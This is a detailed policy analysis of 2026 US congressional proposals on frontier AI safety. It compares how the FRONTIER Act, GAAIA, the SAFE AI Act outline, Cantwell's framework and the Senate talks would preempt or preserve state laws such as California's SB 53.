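- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The bill also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. GAAIA had not given the secretary this power.

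Section 9 preempts state rules for AI developers on only three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. AB 2013 and SB 942 would remain in force because neither is about catastrophic risk. The savings clause also preserves general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules on state governments' own use of AI.

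These changes won over Public Knowledge, whose analyst Nicholas Garcia called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" for managing risks from frontier models. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in its *ICYMI* that the narrower preemption had answered the group's central concern. The office had an interest in giving that explanation, but it fits what the group had said in June.

The bill also had the narrower preemption and stronger federal powers that the institute's commentary had asked for. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow there, described it as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." He added that it still had flaws and that passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift." His comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favorable reactions compiled by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. In the same collection, Nathan Calvin of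 the advocacy group Encode AI wrote that "important issues remain."

Privacy and civil liberties groups have less to fear from this version, but its wording leaves some risk. The bill counts any company that builds or owns an AI model as a developer unless it only deploys the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. The exceptions probably would hold in most cases, because privacy and discrimination are not among the subjects the bill preempts.

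Incident reporting is a bigger worry. The bill ties the disclosures and audits it preempts to catastrophic risk, but its definition of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any kind. A state might therefore be unable to require developers to report failures of an ordinary medical or financial model.

Unions gained little from the rewrite. GAAIA had a workforce title with new disclosures under the federal mass-layoff law, and it would have entitled whistleblowers who lost their jobs to reinstatement and double back pay. The July bill has neither. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections would still remain in force because Section 9 does not cover them.

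### Whether existing frontier safety laws would survive

The July bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subject areas. Trahan's section-by-section summary repeats that phrase but describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which were already law. Whether the bill would preempt these laws depends on what "new" means, and the bill does not define it.

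The most natural reading is that an obligation is new if a state created it after the federal act passed. The three state laws would then survive, and the ban on enforcement would apply only to laws that states later passed despite the act. States could also point out that GAAIA had expressly barred them from continuing laws "in effect," and that the sponsors dropped those words in July.

Companies would argue that an obligation is new if it goes beyond what federal law requires. SB 53 could then stay in force only where it matched the federal rules, and Illinois could not require anything of auditors that Congress had not. This reading fits the sponsors' purpose much better, because if the existing laws survived, developers would have to follow three state laws as well as the federal one instead of the single standard that Trahan promised.

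Courts usually give little weight to a summary from one member's office when the statute's text supports a different reading. The Supreme Court has been less consistent about unclear preemption clauses. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), it favored the reading that displaces less state law, but in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, it refused to presume that an express clause should be read that way.

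The text clearly blocks future state laws in the three areas. Its sponsors also meant it to stop enforcement of existing laws, but they did not say so plainly, and the states seem to have a slightly better argument based on the wording alone. Even if the states won, they would have trouble improving their laws, because an amendment that shortened a reporting deadline would probably count as a new obligation. New York and Illinois would face a further dispute if the act passed before January 2027, because their laws have been enacted but developers would not yet have to comply. Congress could avoid these problems by adding a cutoff date or deleting the word "new."

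### The missing sunset and the delay in federal duties

GAAIA's preemption was broader, but it would have ended after three years. Section 9 has no sunset, so states would get their authority back only if Congress voted to return it. ARI objected to this, and the objection is stronger because the Commerce Department could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which models and developers the act covers. Federal duties could therefore shrink by regulation while the limits on states stayed the same.

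ARI's other main objection was about timing. Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. ARI expected a working market for federal audits to take years to develop. If companies' reading of "new" prevailed, California would have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework requirement immediately, and there might be no law requiring such a framework for up to a year.

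Some of the bill's supporters shared this concern. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted to make sure that "state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready," according to Trahan's office. The sponsors could easily have fixed this by delaying Section 9 until the federal duties began, and it is hard to see what a company that intended to comply would have lost.

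### Trahan's November revisions

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of what her announcement called "her updated" FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later. The opening of the announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, does not mention Obernolte, and Broadband Breakfast does not report that he agreed to the changes, so they are best understood as Trahan's own proposal. The text of the bill that she and Obernolte introduced in July has not changed.

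Her summary calls for "floor preemption." State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and the act would preempt weaker ones. Because this applies to both existing and future laws, the meaning of "new" would matter much less. Floor preemption would also answer Carson's complaint about the ceiling and most of ARI's complaint about the sunset, because a permanent floor would still let states pass stronger laws. The timing problem would shrink if stronger state laws stayed in force until the federal duties began.

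A floor needs a test for which laws are more protective, and that test could be difficult to apply. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but a state might combine a short deadline with a narrow definition of an incident. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or provision by provision. Broadband Breakfast also asked who would make the decision. If the Commerce Department did, an administration hostile to state rules could find that very few qualified.

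The revisions also give up much of what Trahan and her cosponsors had offered Republicans. Developers would no longer have one standard to follow, because any state could add stricter rules. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a federal minimum standard easier to pass there than it was in July. Trahan also sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would probably consider the bill. But the July bill expires with the current Congress, and Trump, who wants states kept out of regulating AI development altogether, could veto a new one. Subramanyam supported the July bill on the grounds that it could become law, and that argument is weaker for the November version.

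## Democrats who want a federal floor

On November 19, 2026, the day Trahan announced her switch to floor preemption, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. This frontier safety bill would set a federal floor and let states go further. Ted Lieu, who joins the top four House Democratic leaders in January, also wants a floor. Senate Democrats are further from agreement. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota took part in talks on a draft that would override state AI laws, while Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, published her own plan without legislative text.

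### The case for letting states go further

A federal floor would protect people in the many states that have no frontier safety law, without weakening strong laws elsewhere. If Congress set the standard too low, or the federal agency in charge neglected to enforce it, states could compensate with their own laws. Under a ceiling, they would have to persuade Congress to act again.

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups made this case in a letter to the Senate. They asked for mandatory federal standards and independent audits, and for states to keep the right to add their own rules. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank. Public Knowledge had praised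 the July FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from going further on three subjects, but it also signed the letter, so it evidently did not prefer a ceiling.

A strong federal bill can still do more harm than good if it displaces too much state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called GAAIA "net-negative as written" for that reason.

Congress has written floors before, and they can work even when it is hard to say which of two laws is stricter. Under the federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA, a conflicting state privacy law stays in force if it is "more stringent." The regulations define that phrase in some detail, and it includes state laws that give patients greater access to their own records. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers financial privacy, also preserves state laws that protect consumers better, but it lets a federal agency decide which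 ones do. For an AI bill, the HIPAA approach looks safer for states. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley approach, agencies under Trump would apply the test until January 2029, and his administration has already gone to court against one state's AI law.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

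Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would empower states "to adopt stronger protections for their communities." That wording clearly covers future laws. Existing laws stronger than the federal rules would presumably also stay in force, since it would be odd to let California pass a strict law in 2028 but not keep one from 2025.

Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Her support is useful to Democrats because it shows that at least one Republican will back federal safety rules without asking states to give up their authority in return. It is weak evidence about how other Republicans would vote, because Maloy is only one member and Utah has its own AI laws to protect.

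The effect of a federal floor depends largely on text that the sponsors have not published. Trahan's floor would preempt state laws weaker than the federal act, whereas Jacobs mentioned only states' freedom to adopt stronger ones. The difference may matter little to the public, since companies would have to meet the higher federal standard either way. It matters more to companies, which might have to file a second report in a different format if a weaker state law stayed in force.

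The drafters also need to address state laws on subjects the federal act does not cover. If the act did not cover whistleblowers, a state law protecting them would have no federal provision to exceed, and a carelessly written floor clause could leave that law's status in doubt. Beyer said the three were still seeking comments on the text from experts and working with the relevant committees, so there is time to fix this.

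### Lieu and the House Democratic commission

House Democrats also have a commission on AI, which Lieu leads with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. The commission rejected GAAIA in June, saying the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Lieu told reporters a few days later that the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders. He agreed with Trahan about the urgency but said she had not built a consensus, according to Roll Call.

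He also promised that the commission would have a framework "by the end of the year" to propose to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The commission apparently had not released the finished framework by early December, but it has still attracted criticism. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reported that its members had received outsized financial support that seemed intended to shape the party's response to AI. This is a reason to read the framework closely, but it does not show what the framework will contain. Much of the industry wants a single national standard, which a plan built on a floor would not provide.

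Lieu's position is clearer, though he has described it in different ways. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On November 9, 2026, he said he would reject a bill that treated the federal standard as a ceiling. The statements are compatible if he meant in 2025 that federal rules should displace only weaker state laws. But the earlier one sounds closer to the bargain that Trahan struck in June, and Lieu may have hardened his position since.

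His pitch to companies also fits a ceiling better than a floor. He asked them whether they would prefer federal regulation or "50 states to do it," but under a floor they could face both.

House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on November 18, so his views now carry more weight than an ordinary member's. Broadband Breakfast reported that he is drafting a bill that would set a federal floor for testing, auditing and disclosure. He also wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends. He introduced that bill in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. States would find it hard to provide such a power for the whole country, so it is a good example of what federal law can add whatever Congress decides about preemption.

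### What Cantwell has left open

Cantwell's framework, published on October 7, has six points and no legislative text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards for frontier models, including standards on loss of control and AI agents that escape secure test environments. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Developers would have to disclose risks and report safety incidents. A committee aide said the penalties were still open for discussion.

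This is tougher than the approach Cantwell took earlier in 2026, when she cosponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that called for voluntary testing standards. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes the new standards as mandatory.

Roll Call's account of the framework includes nothing about preemption. A set of principles cannot displace or protect a state law, so the question will remain open until Cantwell writes a bill. The answer matters more because her plan is broad, covering children's use of AI and the use of AI in "consequential decisions" about people as well as frontier safety. A preemption clause as broad as the plan could reach Colorado's law on automated decisions and state rules on chatbots for minors, which the July FRONTIER Act would leave alone. The aide said the framework might become more than one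 bill, which would make it easier to have different preemption rules for each subject.

Cantwell has accepted broad preemption before. In April 2024, when she chaired the Commerce Committee, she released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The draft would have displaced the comprehensive privacy laws that more than a dozen states had passed, including California's, and blocked future ones. In return, Americans would have gained national privacy rights and the ability to sue companies over many violations.

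The draft's long savings clause would have let states keep their general consumer protection and civil rights laws, and their laws on subjects such as data breaches and the privacy of students and employees. California's privacy agency opposed the draft anyway, and a group of state attorneys general asked Congress for a floor instead. The bill stalled that June after House leaders objected to it and the committee canceled a vote.

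Two years earlier, Cantwell had refused to support another privacy bill that would have preempted state laws, mainly because she thought its enforcement was too weak. These episodes suggest that she judges preemption by what the public gets in return. She might therefore accept a ceiling on some subjects if the federal standards were strong and people could enforce them. But her record on privacy is an imperfect guide to her views on AI, because new risks appear faster in AI and she drafted the 2024 bill before her long fight against the moratorium.

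### The argument that a federal law must preempt

Two days after Cantwell released her framework, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a response titled *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026). Londono argued that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute." He wrote that experience with other digital technologies had shown that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating."

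A floor leaves this problem unsolved and could even add to it at first, because companies would have to follow a new federal law along with every stricter state one. There is also a fairness problem. A frontier developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set rules for the whole country, and people in other states have no vote on them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), says that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 would have ramifications across the United States and abroad.

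The usual reply is that states act faster. When the SAFE AI outline appeared, SB 53 was more than a year old and California was already considering how to go beyond it. The state released recommendations for mandatory baseline standards on November 18, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law.

States' ability to legislate quickly is a good argument against a permanent federal ceiling, particularly for a technology that changes this fast. It is less persuasive against all preemption, because a state can also pass a bad law quickly, and companies elsewhere may have to comply with it. Privacy law, probably the most relevant of Cato's other digital examples, offers some support to both sides. Companies face many overlapping state laws, but Congress has failed for years to pass a comprehensive one.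 If Congress had told states to wait, most Americans would have had fewer privacy rights in the meantime.

### The Senate talks

In September 2026, few people had seen the bill with the best chance of passing. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and other people close to the talks. The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

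The negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear how many state laws they meant to override. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill addressed only those risks but displaced state AI laws in general, the public would lose far more than it gained. A preemption clause limited to frontier safety laws would be closer to the July FRONTIER Act.

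Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. She said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar was willing to discuss a draft that included preemption, but the focus on testing does not show that she accepted it. Negotiators often leave the hardest trade until last, and Republicans might have offered stronger testing in exchange for preemption.

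Cantwell was not part of the talks, although she is the senior Democrat on the committee that would normally handle such a bill. She raised her concerns in public on September 9, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) placed them within a wider dispute over how far the legislation should go. Her framework a month later shows more clearly that she wanted binding standards and continuous testing, with a large role for the government. Cruz, by contrast, spoke of "independent judges" of safety and said a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws," Roll Call reported. Cantwell's known disagreement with the talks is mostly about the strength of federal oversight, and it does not show that she firmly objects to preemption.

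### What Democratic control changes

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cited Reuters.

Control of Congress will help Democrats most in stopping preemption. Until now, their main protection has been the Senate's 60-vote rule, which Republicans tried to avoid in 2025 through budget reconciliation. Republicans will no longer have the majorities to try that again. Democrats will also chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor, so Scalise can't schedule a vote on a moratorium or lead an effort to add one to the defense bill. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again.

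Passing a floor will be much harder. Democrats can get one through the House on their own, but they will be well short of 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. They could attach a floor to the defense bill or a spending bill, but many of them objected when Republicans tried to use the defense bill for preemption in 2025.

If Congress passes nothing, state laws stay in force, subject to the Justice Department's lawsuits. Democrats who mainly want to protect those laws can therefore wait until Trump leaves office, but those who think frontier AI needs federal oversight soon will probably have to offer Republicans something. This difference could divide the party more in 2027 than it did in 2025, when opposing a moratorium with no federal rules attached was an easy choice.

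Democrats have not settled on a process either. In late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The committee could bring the rival plans together, but it might also compete with Cantwell's committee for control of the bill.

Republicans keep control of both chambers until the new Congress meets in January. They could try to pass preemption before then, but they would need Democratic votes in the Senate unless they used reconciliation again.

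### Two state laws under five federal proposals

Suppose that in 2028 a state requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of their catastrophic risk controls every three months. That is stricter than any of the three existing frontier safety laws, and SB 53 requires no such audits at all. The table compares how the proposals would affect this law and SB 53, assuming that the moratorium had passed in July 2025 and that each of the other proposals became law in January 2027.

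| Federal proposal | SB 53 as it stands | Stricter audit law from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (House version) | California could not enforce it until 2035 | The state could pass it but not enforce it until 2035 |
| GAAIA | Main duties blocked until 2030 | Mostly blocked until 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear, because the bill does not define "new" obligations | Blocked with no end date |
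| FRONTIER Act, November revisions | Survives where it protects people more than the federal act | Survives if it protects people more than the federal act |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Survives, at least where it is stronger than the federal act | Survives if it is stronger than the federal act |

The Blackburn–Cruz version of the moratorium would have ended in 2030, and only states that took the broadband money would have had to comply. Under GAAIA, a state might have kept part of its audit law by limiting it to models already released. But GAAIA would have stopped states from establishing laws on model development, not just enforcing them, so a state that passed its audit law in 2028 might have had to pass it again after the preemption expired.

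Under Trahan's November revisions, courts that compared the state and federal laws as a whole might find SB 53 weaker, because only the FRONTIER Act requires audits. California could then no longer enforce SB 53, while the stricter law from 2028 would survive. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would avoid this and let California keep any reporting deadline shorter than the federal one.
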